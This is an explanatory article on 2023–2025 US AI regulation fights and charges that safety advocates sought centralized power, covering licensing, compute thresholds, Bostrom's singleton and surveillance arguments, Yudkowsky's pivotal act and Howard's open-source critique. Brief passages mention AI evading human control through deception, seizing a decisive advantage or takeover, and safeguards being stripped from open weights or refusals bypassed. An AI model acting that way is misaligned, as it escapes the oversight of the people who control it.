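# Accusations that AI safety advocates sought centralized power in the regulation fights of 2023–2025

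## What did safety advocates propose, and what were they accused of?

AI regulation became a national political question in the United States in 2023, months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Legislators, companies and campaign groups argued over whether the government should control how developers build the most capable AI systems. Safety advocates feared that such systems could kill on a large scale or escape human control, and they proposed rules that ranged from safety reports to government licenses. Many opponents replied that the rules were a way to centralize power. Some thought the advocates wanted that power for themselves. Others expected it to go to a few large companies, or to governments that would have to monitor every big computer to enforce the rules.

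### Who took part

Safety advocates are people and groups who want rules on advanced AI because they think it could cause mass death or escape human control. The best known in 2023 was the Future of Life Institute, whose founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype cofounder Jaan Tallinn. Fortune (2023) ranked it among the most vocal groups calling for AI regulation. In their accusations, critics often named effective altruism (EA), a philanthropic movement that funds much AI safety work.

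The large AI companies included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, a startup founded by former OpenAI researchers. They disagreed about regulation. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive asked for a licensing agency, while IBM's witness told the senators that they did not need a new agency. The companies also employed people who shared the safety advocates' fears, so the two groups overlapped.

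Most of the critics came from three groups: open-source developers, who publish AI models for others to use and change; accelerationists, whose online movement calls itself e/acc and who believe people should develop AI as fast as possible; and free-market think tanks, which distrust new technology regulation in general. Adam Thierer, an analyst at one of these think tanks, the R Street Institute, spoke during the 2023 hearings of a "full-blown war on computation". In Digital Future Daily's *5 questions for Adam Thierer*, he listed proposals for licensing regimes, restrictions on data centers and chips, a possible international regulator and, at the extreme, widespread surveillance. He said he could not remember anyone proposing anything of the kind nine months earlier. He added that many open-source developers, who did not share his market politics, were terrified of being the first casualties.

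### Thresholds, open weights and capture

Licensing means that a developer needs government permission before training or releasing certain AI models. Most advocates wanted it only for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, so regulators would need a way to identify these models in advance. The usual proposal was to count the floating-point operations (FLOP), a measure of arithmetic, used to train a model. The total depends on how many specialized chips the developer uses, how fast they run and for how long. A regulator can therefore estimate it before anyone knows what the finished model can do.

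A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. American proposals repeatedly use the figure of 10^26 FLOP. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI (Federal Register, 2023) also mentions computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach 10^26 operations. A compute limit, which is stricter, caps how much computation anyone may use to train a model, or how many chips anyone may hold without oversight.

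Supporters of compute thresholds admitted that the thresholds are crude. Anderljung and Korinek (2024), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, called computation a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk. A fixed threshold also catches more models every year, as developers spend more and chips improve. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. So a rule written for a handful of very large models will cover many more within a few years, unless officials keep raising the threshold.

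The dispute was sharper over open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers produced by training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, while others publish them, which most people in these debates called open-sourcing. A regulator can order a company to switch off a service, but it cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Built-in safeguards are also easy to remove once the weights are public. Anderljung and Korinek cite a study in which researchers removed the safety filters from one of Meta's published models for less than $200. They supported open release of ordinary models but urged "great restraint" for frontier ones, which could amount to a ban for a developer that releases all its models openly.

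Regulatory capture occurs when rules come to serve the firms that legislators meant to restrain, often by keeping out competitors. This can happen without bribery or bad faith. The rules may demand paperwork that only a large legal department can produce, or a regulator may hire its experts from the industry and absorb the industry's assumptions from them.

### The proposals, 2023 to 2025

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. It also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power and liability for harm. More than 31,000 people eventually signed it. Days after its release, the institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter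 Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it was not asking for a halt to all AI research.

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to a Senate subcommittee an agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the license. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, he suggested a compute threshold as the easiest line to draw, though he preferred tests of what a model can do, and he asked the senators to spare startups, independent researchers and open-source projects. Six days later, according to the law firm Pillsbury, OpenAI went further and argued for an international authority that could inspect the most capable systems and restrict their deployment.

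*Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper published in July 2023 by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, proposed safety standards, reporting duties and ways to compel compliance. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They proposed licenses only for the highest-risk activities and thought that licensing the AI systems of the time could burden developers out of proportion to the danger.

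In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, who had led the May hearing, proposed a framework for regulating AI. The plan, which Blumenthal's office published, would have created an independent body to license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models. It gave GPT-4 as an example, so it covered a product already on sale, whereas Altman and the white paper had focused on future systems. It would also have let people harmed by AI sue. The Center for AI Policy, a safety group, endorsed the plan in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* and asked that the new body be free to adjust its thresholds as training methods improved.

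Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers training models above 10^26 FLOP to tell the government about planned and current training, their protections against theft and the results of their safety tests, but they did not need permission to train. Anderljung and Korinek doubted that the government could do much even if a report alarmed it. On open weights, Biden ordered only a public consultation and a report. President Trump's administration rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes. xAI's Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates to have passed 10^26 FLOP, came out the following month. So no model above that threshold is publicly known to have been released while the order was in force, although the duty to report covered training still under way.

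California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans, and would have let the state's attorney general sue them. It would not have required a license. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

**2025: the fight over state laws.** This time the critics made the proposal, when Republicans in Congress sought a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws. Safety advocates fought the ban, and the Senate struck it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. Trump pursued the same aim in an executive order of December 11, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

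Altman, the white paper and the two senators all suggested requiring licenses within five months of 2023, but none of those plans became law. Biden's order, the only federal rule on the list that took effect, required reports. Nobody on the list proposed liability alone, but Hawley came close at the May hearing when he asked the witnesses, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" He said federal agencies usually end up under the control of the interests they regulate. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher testifying beside Altman, objected that a lawsuit can take a decade or more. Four months later, Hawley put his name to a licensing plan. The exchange about lawsuits matters for the later accusations because a liability rule gives no official a veto over what anyone builds. Instead, private claimants sue after the harm and courts decide the case.

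### Three different charges

The complaint that safety rules were a power grab combines three separate claims. The motive charge is that safety advocates want power or world control for themselves. The capture charge is that their rules would, intentionally or not, entrench large AI companies. The enforcement charge is that the rules can work only with surveillance and central control, whatever their proponents intend. Any one of these can be true while the other two are false. To see this, suppose a law required a license from a new national agency to train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and applicants had to pass safety tests and admit inspectors to their data centers.

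If the campaigners who drafted this law expected to run the agency and privately wanted to choose who gets to build advanced AI, the charge about their motive would be correct. But if the tests were cheap, newcomers got licenses as easily as Google, and inspectors had only a dozen buildings to visit, no company would gain a protected position and nobody outside those buildings would be under watch.

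The same law could instead have honest authors who want no part in running it. Inspections would still cover only a dozen buildings, but the tests would cost $50 million and take a year. Only three companies could afford that, and before long their former employees would be writing the tests. The law would benefit those companies, though nobody planned it, and the state would learn nothing about ordinary computer users, so only the accusation of capture would be true.

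The charge about enforcement applies even if the proposals' authors are honest and the tests are free. If training methods improved so fast that developers needed only a third as much computation each year for the same result, a model that once took 10^26 FLOP would take about 1.4 × 10^23 after six years. Epoch AI counted at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 by May 2025. To control the same capability, the agency would have to lower its threshold, track chips in universities and small firms, and press foreign governments to do the same, even though nobody wanted this outcome and no company would profit from it.

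Evidence of motive would be private correspondence, plans for staffing a new agency, and whether advocates also backed rules that gave them no role. Public denials are weak evidence. When Senator John Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules he had just proposed, Altman answered that he loved his current job and added that he held no equity in OpenAI. Marcus vouched for Altman's sincerity about the dangers, but a person can sincerely fear a technology and still want to control it. The pause letter's signatories wrote that decisions of this size must not fall to "unelected tech leaders". That is hard to reconcile with a scheme to empower those leaders, but it doesn't show whom the signatories would have trusted instead.

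Regulatory capture is judged by the cost of compliance relative to a small firm's budget, who lobbied for which clause, who moves between agency and industry, and which firms remain in the market afterwards, regardless of anyone's intentions. Supporters of regulation conceded early that capture could happen. Marcus, who wanted an agency, warned the senators of rules so burdensome "that only the big players can do it". Blumenthal and Hawley included conflict-of-interest rules in their framework for this reason. Anderljung and Korinek accepted that the market for the most advanced systems might become more concentrated, and recommended subsidies and antitrust law in response. These concessions show only that there was a risk. Since none of the licensing plans took effect, there is no regulated market to examine, and the case has to rest on lobbying records, cost estimates and the history of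 other industries.

Whether the charge about enforcement is right depends on how many sites inspectors would have to watch, whether they could check a training run without seeing what customers do, and what happens when a country stays out. Biden's order directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring foreign resellers of American cloud computing to verify their foreign customers' identities and record payment sources, internet addresses and times of access. Banks do much the same with their clients, so this is a long way from universal surveillance, but it is a small piece of evidence that a government interested in large training runs soon becomes interested in who is renting the machines.

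People who shared the fear of AI argued over this charge among themselves. In September 2023 a group of them debated a pause, and Scott Alexander summarized the exchange in *Pause For Thought* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. There was some agreement that a successful pause would mean governments monitoring high-performance chips and refusing to export them to countries outside the agreement. Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause, thought such a treaty could succeed only with some level of global tyranny. David Manheim, who favored a form of pause, replied that most treaties do some good and that none had yet led to tyranny. Alexander thought it silly to worry about world dictatorship, because global treaties fail when countries don't sign them or when they don't work. His forecast of failure is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the charge about enforcement, because Belrose's claim was about what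 success would require.

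## What had AI-risk writers said about central control?

People who feared advanced AI had been writing about global control for two decades before they argued over a pause. Most of the passages that critics later quoted came from two writers. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whom Thierer and the investor Peter Thiel would both cite, directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University and studied technologies that could end civilization. He described forms of world order but mostly declined to say whether he wanted them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who cofounded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, has argued since the 2000s that a superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. He wrote about what somebody would have to do, by force if necessary, to stop a dangerous AI.

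### A single decision-maker for the world

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, used "singleton" to mean a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and could control the main features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory.

This leaves open who or what the agency is. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could challenge. It could even be a moral code, if so many people followed it and favored fellow followers that joining was in the holdouts' interest. Bostrom therefore called the concept much broader than world government. He added that a singleton could contain as many independent people with conflicting goals as a liberal democracy does.

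Bostrom grouped such different things together because all of them could solve global coordination problems, in which every party would gain if all held back but none dares to do so alone. Two states in an arms race would both be safer and richer with fewer weapons, but neither can safely disarm first. An agency with authority over both could order them to disarm. His other examples were a wasteful race to colonize space and a small group that gets superintelligence first and uses it against everyone else.

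He worried most that a singleton might turn out bad. When a country ruins itself, other countries may overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or give its reformers a model to copy. A bad singleton has no neighbors to do any of this, so the whole civilization goes bad with it. He also warned that trying to create a singleton by force, against powerful opponents, could be costly and risky.

The note ends with Bostrom's "singleton hypothesis", which is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He thought this "more likely true than not" but gave no date. His evidence was the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, nation states and international bodies. He expected better surveillance, lie detection, mind control and AI to help a singleton form, but thought cryptography might hinder one that relied on strong central control.

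A hostile reader would probably object to the sentence "Once formed, a future singleton might be perpetually stable", because Bostrom then names surveillance and mind control as the means of stability. In context, the sentence is a prediction that applies to a tyranny as much as to a republic. It strengthens his worry about bad singletons, since nobody could undo the mistake. But the note isn't entirely neutral, because Bostrom also gave "one reason for favoring" a singleton of a good type. A critic who quotes that phrase along with the forecast has quoted him accurately, if selectively.

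The note also mentions in passing that an agency with a decisive lead in AI could use it to stop others from catching up. Bostrom developed this idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he defined a "decisive strategic advantage" as technological and other superiority great enough for complete world domination. Whether any project gains one depends on how fast AI improves. If an AI can improve itself from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or weeks, a project that is a few months ahead finishes before its rivals start, and it can then suppress them and form a singleton. If that improvement takes decades, several projects are likely to keep pace with one another.

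Much of the book concerns an AI that seizes the advantage for itself, which Bostrom regarded as a catastrophe, although the phrase "world domination" is easy to quote against him. He also asked whether people who had such an advantage would use it, and compared them with the United States, which did not use its monopoly on atomic bombs in the late 1940s to conquer the world. As a safeguard, he proposed that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ideals, but this principle comes with no means of enforcement. Even with the principle, anyone who believes that some group will end up with power over the whole world has a strong reason to want the right group to get there first.

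### The urn and the freedom tag

Most of the later quotations about surveillance come from Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, published in *Global Policy* in 2019. The paper compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, or beneficial, and some have been gray. A black ball would be a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". People can draw balls but cannot put them back, and Bostrom thought humanity had avoided a black ball so far by luck.

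Bostrom's main illustration was an atomic bomb that anyone could make from a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Real atomic bombs take several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which only a large industrial effort can produce. In his hypothetical, governments might ban physics research, but the secret would leak or somebody would rediscover it. They might also confiscate glass and batteries, and enforce the ban with informants, police raids, constant digital monitoring and executions on the spot. Some cities would still be destroyed from time to time. Bostrom called this the optimistic scenario because law and order would survive, whereas in the other scenario they would collapse.

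The hypothesis itself is conditional. If technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he called the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot watch their populations closely enough to stop nearly every individual or small group that plans something highly illegal.
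- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when vital security interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

He defined devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He considered it an open question whether the hypothesis was true, but thought it unreasonable to be at all confident that it was false.

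Bostrom arrived at surveillance by ruling out the alternatives. He thought halting invention everywhere was unrealistic and would itself be an existential catastrophe, a point on which accelerationists, who later treated him as an enemy of technology, could agree. Changing people's motives would help very little, because some weapons would need only one willing user. He estimated that halving the number of such people might cut the risk from easily used weapons by only 5 or 10 percent, since nobody knows how powerful the next weapon will be. It might let one person kill a million people, or everybody. Suppose the number of willing users needed for devastation is equally likely to fall within any of four successive factors of ten. Halving the supply of users then makes a difference across only about 0.3 of one factor of ten, which is 7.5 percent of the range. The remaining options were extremely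 effective policing and strong global governance.

He sketched a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what such policing could look like. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted video and sound to computers. AI software classifies what the wearer is doing and forwards anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough sensors of their own. He calculated that covering the whole world would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world output. In a footnote, he explains that he chose the Orwellian name intentionally, as a reminder of the ways people could use such a system.

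The tag, which the AI researcher Matthew Barnett later brought into the argument over compute limits, was a response to one kind of black ball, a weapon so simple that almost anyone could use it. Bostrom also described dangers that arise because a few powerful states have an incentive to do something destructive, such as striking first in a nuclear war. He listed artificial intelligence as a possible source of this second danger, and a footnote gave the example of a developer who launches an unsafe AI because a more reckless rival is close behind. Watching ordinary citizens does little to stop a race between states or large developers. Bostrom thought such surveillance might even make matters worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on governments with firm control over their own people. For these cases he proposed an international institution that could forbid the dangerous act and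 send inspectors.

So a critic who uses the freedom tag to describe what AI regulation needs has to show that advanced AI resembles the glass-and-battery bomb. Whether it does depends on how many people will be able to build or run a dangerous system. If only a few companies can, inspectors can visit them. If anyone can download the weights of a model that helps design a pandemic virus, AI has become the kind of technology for which Bostrom thought surveillance necessary. He also made milder suggestions for limiting access in biology, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA for customers instead of letting anybody buy a machine that makes it. AI companies that keep their weights private and sell access work in much the same way, and open-source developers were fighting this arrangement.

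### Did Bostrom recommend surveillance?

Some of Bostrom's own colleagues were among the first to accuse him of advocating central control. Carla Zoe Cremer worked at his institute and Luke Kemp at a similar center in Cambridge. Their 2021 paper, *Democratising Risk*, criticized the dominant approach to studying human extinction, which they traced largely to Bostrom's early papers. They objected that the approach rests on moral views few people share and "advocates for dangerous mitigation strategies". They wrote that his vulnerable world paper "argues for the need for extreme, ubiquitous surveillance and policing systems", which an authoritarian state could take over.

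Defenders answered that this misstated the paper. Bostrom called his argument a *pro tanto* reason, a philosopher's term for a reason that counts in favor of something but that other reasons may outweigh. For example, a drug's ability to cure an infection is a pro tanto reason to take it, but a doctor must weigh that benefit against the liver damage it may cause before recommending it. Bostrom wrote that the strength of his reason was roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He also wrote, "This paper offers no judgment about the overall balance of these arguments."

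He also warned that surveillance could help despots protect themselves from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose itself on every part of life. People who believed that everything was on the record might grow timid and conventional. If a world government fell to a bad enough ideology, it might mean "game over for political progress", since no rival society would be left to show a better way. As Cremer and Kemp point out, his own definition of existential catastrophe includes a future in which humanity reaches full technological power in an irredeemably flawed form, and a permanent world tyranny would seem to qualify.

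The critics also had a good deal of evidence. Bostrom's paper, published in a policy journal, opens with a box of "policy implications". In one of them, he supposes an invention that lets individuals kill hundreds of millions of people with easily available materials. He writes that for civilization to have a general ability to deal with such inventions, "it would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". This is probably the paper's most damaging sentence when quoted alone, because without its first half it reads as a demand. He closes the paper by advising anyone able to influence policing or global governance to consider that fundamental changes in those areas "may be the only way" to protect civilization in general. He ended an essay for the magazine Aeon with almost the same words. Critics also complained that "turnkey totalitarianism", his phrase for a ready-made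 surveillance system that a tyrant could switch on, had been the centerpiece of his public interviews, including a TED event and a conversation with the podcaster Sam Harris, where the philosophical qualifications carried less weight.

One reader foresaw this while the paper was still a draft, and suggested in an online forum that Bostrom reconsider the panopticon passage before publishing it, even though it was clearly an extreme hypothetical. Others later said he should have written either philosophy, which can follow an assumption wherever it leads, or advice to governments, which must address the history of secret police. Bostrom had devoted about a paragraph to the dangers of such surveillance, along with some later remarks on safeguards, and explained that the objections were already well known.

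The defenders are right that Bostrom nowhere says governments should, all things considered, build the panopticon, and that Cremer and Kemp's sentence leaves out the condition on which his argument depends. But some defenders went further and said he was only describing what would follow if the hypothesis turned out to be true, which is harder to reconcile with what he wrote about timing. He argued that a surveillance system would take many years to build, while the warning before a disaster might be only hours or days, so waiting until the danger is plain could mean waiting too long. He considered building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He admitted that this would create a risk of tyranny even if nobody intended to switch it on, and discussed safeguards such as requiring several independent bodies to give permission before the system could operate. Then he wrote that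 "it might be worth accepting that risk". Anyone persuaded by this would have to decide about surveillance before learning whether the world is vulnerable.

Two other passages are awkward for Bostrom's defenders. In one, he imagined a germ that could kill billions after a single release, and wrote that a country which refused the necessary controls because "it values personal freedom too highly" would be a delinquent member of the international community. In the other, he said that, as far as his hypothesis was concerned, it would in theory be satisfactory if one superpower grew strong enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. In both passages he was working out the implications of a terrible assumption. His practical suggestions were much smaller: tracking dangerous laboratory materials, checking the backgrounds of staff, and making biotech suppliers verify their customers'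 identities, much as Biden's order later sought to do for cloud computing.

### A private group acting alone

In Bostrom's 2019 paper, states do the surveillance and policing. Yudkowsky's "pivotal act" would be carried out by whoever first builds a powerful AI, which could be a company. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) listed his reasons for expecting artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, to kill everyone. Several points early in the list together form an argument about control.

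Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a careful developer could not prevent disaster just by refraining from building dangerous AI, because a careless one would eventually catch up. His recurring example of a careless developer was Facebook's AI laboratory. GPUs, the chips that AI runs on, are all over the world, he wrote, and researchers keep publishing better methods. He predicted that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. Building a weak, harmless AI would not stop them either. He concluded that while only one or a few developers have AGI, "they must execute some 'pivotal act', strong enough to flip the gameboard", meaning an act that prevents everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world.

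His usual example of a pivotal act was to "burn all GPUs" using tiny AI-designed machines. He immediately added that he did not advocate it. He said he had chosen something slightly more drastic than necessary so that he could truthfully tell shocked people that it was, and so that readers would grasp how powerful the AI would have to be. All the pivotal acts he knew of were outside what people were willing to discuss in public, and he expected that to remain true.

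In that disclaimer, Yudkowsky disowned the example but kept the requirement, and he did not name the acts he considered realistic. A reader who already distrusted him could reasonably find this more worrying than an open plan. He also said he would accept an AGI that carried out such a task with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought the likely alternative was that everybody would die, and on that assumption the risk is worth taking. To anyone who rejects the assumption, he sounds like a stranger prepared to gamble with their life.

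The limits Yudkowsky put on his argument bear on the charge about motive. He did not think any group, including his own, was on course to build an AI safe enough to use in this way, and the essay is mostly about why the attempt would fail. He described the act as a way to stop others from building something and said nothing there about governing them afterwards. But one reader objected that burning the chips once would achieve little if factories could make new ones. Meeting this objection would require a lasting means of prevention, and whoever held it would have at least part of what Bostrom called a singleton, the ability to stop any rival from arising in the most important technology.

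Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had argued against the idea in an online essay in April 2022, about two months before *AGI Ruin* appeared. He wrote that a team planning to use its AI to shut down every other AI project by force, for instance by sabotaging computers, must take a hostile attitude toward the rest of the world. Outsiders would see the team as a threat and stop cooperating, and its members would distrust any colleague who voiced doubts. If they obtained a powerful technology, he thought, they would feel pressure to use it before competitors could defend themselves, and might act rashly, making a catastrophe more likely. Critch shared the goal of keeping reckless projects from destroying the world, but wanted many institutions to achieve it together, with legitimate ways to respond if an AI escaped onto the internet or a country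 developed one unsafely.

Yudkowsky replied that Critch's proposal sounded obviously impossible in real life. He invited Critch to prove him wrong by starting with something much easier, a ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Yudkowsky said he would change how he spoke of pivotal acts if Critch could manage that. Until then, he regarded the proposal as a fairy tale about a better world than this one.

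The reply has some force, because governments had not banned that research worldwide even after a pandemic had killed millions of people and prompted years of argument about laboratory safety. But it addresses only Critch's alternative. Critch had also predicted how other people would treat a group that talked in this way, and that prediction could be right even if every treaty failed. Yudkowsky's readers also argued that a company that destroyed the world's chips would reveal what it had built, and that the nearest government would probably seize the company and its AI. The private route would then leave a state in control, and nobody would have chosen that state for the role.

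### Governments enforcing a treaty

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that if the most powerful developers all agreed to hold back, they would only delay the disaster, unless progress in both chips and software stopped completely across the whole Earth. He did not pursue that exception there, but the next year he asked governments for something close to it. In an article TIME published on March 29, 2023, he explained that he had not signed the Future of Life Institute's pause letter because he thought six months, though better than nothing, was far too little.

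Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. States would shut down the big computer clusters, cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, and track every GPU sold. They would lower the cap as training methods became more efficient. This supports part of the charge about enforcement, since a falling cap would reach ever smaller computers. He accepted this openly, whereas the licensing plans of the following months concentrated on the largest models.

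The article became notorious for what he wrote next. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, he wrote, governments should fear war less than a breach of the moratorium, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that they should make clear that preventing extinction by AI ranked above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies would "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk from large training runs.

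Many readers took this as a call to use nuclear weapons. Two days later, Yudkowsky wrote that he had meant a conventional strike. He said the country whose data center was bombed might retaliate with nuclear weapons, and he wanted governments to accept that risk and announce it beforehand so that nobody started a war by mistake. He still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. The article fits this reading, since it mentions running a risk of nuclear war but never launching nuclear weapons. The proposal is still very alarming, because it asks governments to treat a possible nuclear war as the lesser evil. The case for that depends entirely on Yudkowsky's near-certainty that a superhuman AI built under present conditions would kill everyone.

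In another note he rejected the word "violence". He argued that every law and treaty ultimately rests on force, and that he had only been frank about a drawback that other people hide. He distinguished lawful force, which a state uses under public rules, from unlawful force, such as shooting a city councilor over a bad zoning law.

The distinction also separates the article from the pivotal act. In a pivotal act, a private team decides for the whole world, keeps its plans secret and answers to nobody. If it succeeds, it holds more power than any government. In the article's proposal, elected and unelected governments negotiate a public agreement to give up large training runs, including their own. AI laboratories lose power under such a treaty, including any that safety advocates might have hoped to run. Someone who quotes a text about the pivotal act to explain what the treaty's supporters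 wanted is attributing a plan for a coup to people who wanted a treaty.

The people of a country that refused to sign would see less difference, because in both cases outsiders would destroy their computers without asking them. Yudkowsky conceded that most treaties bind only the countries that join, and that threatening the others would be extraordinary. He cited Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent. Still, a coalition that bombed forbidden data centers would fall well short of a singleton in Bostrom's sense, since it would not control taxation or territory and its members could quarrel or leave. Yudkowsky did not expect governments to adopt the plan, and wrote that he expected everyone to die.

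## Why did open-source developers say that licensing would concentrate power?

No government took up Yudkowsky's treaty, and in the summer of 2023 open-source developers were more worried about a proposal that legislators might adopt. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper by 24 authors, suggested that the most capable models might one day need a government license. Jeremy Howard, a data scientist who cofounded the research and teaching group fast.ai, replied the month it was published that such rules could make a few organizations more powerful than any state. Much of the later open-source case against licensing comes from his essay.

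### What the white paper proposed

Anderljung and colleagues were concerned with general-purpose models that might carry out catastrophic cyberattacks, evade human control through deception or help an amateur make a new biological weapon. They did not think any model then in use was that capable. Governments usually regulate software by setting rules for the hospitals, banks or police forces that use it, and the authors gave three reasons why this would not be enough.

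They called the first problem "unexpected capabilities." Developers cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do, and sometimes find out only after release. Anderljung and Korinek later recalled that researchers had been using GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, for nine months before anyone showed how much better it performed when told to think step by step.

The second problem was deployment safety. A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals. The developer also often can't tell a harmful request from an innocent one, since the same persuasive text may be used as an advertisement or as propaganda.

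The third problem, proliferation, affected open-source developers most. Training a frontier model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running a copy cost very little. When Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers that February, users posted the weights on several websites within a week. In March, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT, although the result fell short of ChatGPT itself.

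The paper proposed that developers test models for dangerous abilities, let outside experts check the results, base release decisions on the risk, and monitor models after release. For example, a chatbot that answers elementary biology questions would need no special restrictions. An assistant that could help design both vaccines and viruses that evade them might be available only to customers whose identity the company had checked. If a model could design a pandemic virus and order its manufacture, the developer should not release it and should consider deleting it.

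"Frontier AI Regulation," a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and others, supported licensing only where other approaches seemed inadequate. It judged voluntary certification too weak and described a supervisory authority that could fine companies or keep their models off the market. Under licensing, a company might need approval to release a model widely, as a drug maker does to sell a medicine, and possibly also to train it. The paper defended the training license on the grounds that thieves can steal a model before its release and that companies use models internally long before the public sees them. It also warned that premature rules could lock in a poor understanding of the technology. Six months later, Anderljung and Anton Korinek were somewhat firmer. They thought that for the riskiest systems, the company might have to prove to a regulator that its model was acceptably safe, instead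 of the regulator having to prove it dangerous.

Anderljung and colleagues thought it might be prudent to withhold dangerous frontier models from open release until developers could show that release was safe. In an appendix, they considered the possibility that someone could download a model trained just below a compute threshold and train it past the threshold. To address this loophole, they suggested minimal requirements for the open release of models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold. If the threshold were 10^26 FLOP, a rule set at a hundredth would cover models trained with as little as 10^24 FLOP.

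### Howard's argument

Howard's essay began as a "red team" review of the white paper, a deliberate search for its weaknesses. The exchange was fairly friendly at first. The white paper lists Howard in its acknowledgments, and he thanked three of its authors, one of them for helping him strengthen the criticism.

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) argued that nobody can make a general-purpose model incapable of harm, just as nobody can make a pen that writes only harmless letters. A developer required to guarantee safety would therefore have to keep the weights and sell access through a narrow service, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. An open-weight model could not offer the same guarantee, even if it were trained exactly like a licensed company's model, because anyone can download it and retrain it for another purpose.

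People inside the licensed company would still have the full model. They could retrain it, study its internal workings and use it to build the next one, and so pull further ahead of everyone who had only the service. If AI turned out to be an ordinary, useful product, Howard thought the damage would be tolerable, amounting to some unnecessary rules and some regulatory capture. He focused on the case in which AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, because the white paper was meant for that case. Full access to a model would then give people more power over others than restricted access would. A board that decided who could train such models would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world".

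Howard expected everyone who wanted power to try to get access to the full models. A thief would only need to bribe or blackmail someone who could copy the weights. Governments and large companies could train their own models, since GPT-4 had cost perhaps $100 million. Ambitious people would seek jobs at the licensed companies or at the agency that issued the licenses. The law-abiding public and many of the independent experts who might have found defenses would have only the restricted services.

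He then argued that limits on training would fail because people could pool their machines over the internet. Gaming computers use the same kind of chip as AI laboratories, and Howard wrote that the world had more computing power in use for games than for AI. Volunteers had already lent their idle computers to Folding@home, a project that studies proteins. To prevent this, governments would have to make every chip manufacturer build in surveillance. He concluded that "bombing data centers and global surveillance of all computers is the only way" to get the compliance that the white paper called for. A footnote limits this claim to the case in which AI is powerful enough to justify such regulation.

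He called the result the Dislightenment, a retreat from the Enlightenment idea that a society is safer when education, votes and technology are widely shared. He feared it would end in violence, because he thought nothing else had ever undone such large differences in power.

Parts of this argument conflict. If weights leak easily, the licensed companies will soon lose their advantage, and Howard's list of people with full access will eventually include organized criminals and anyone who finds the leaked files on a hidden website. He could answer that this is the worst distribution of all, because the unscrupulous get the best models and honest people don't. That fear is coherent, and opponents of other prohibitions have often shared it. But the more leaks one expects, the less reason there is to fear rule by a handful of companies.

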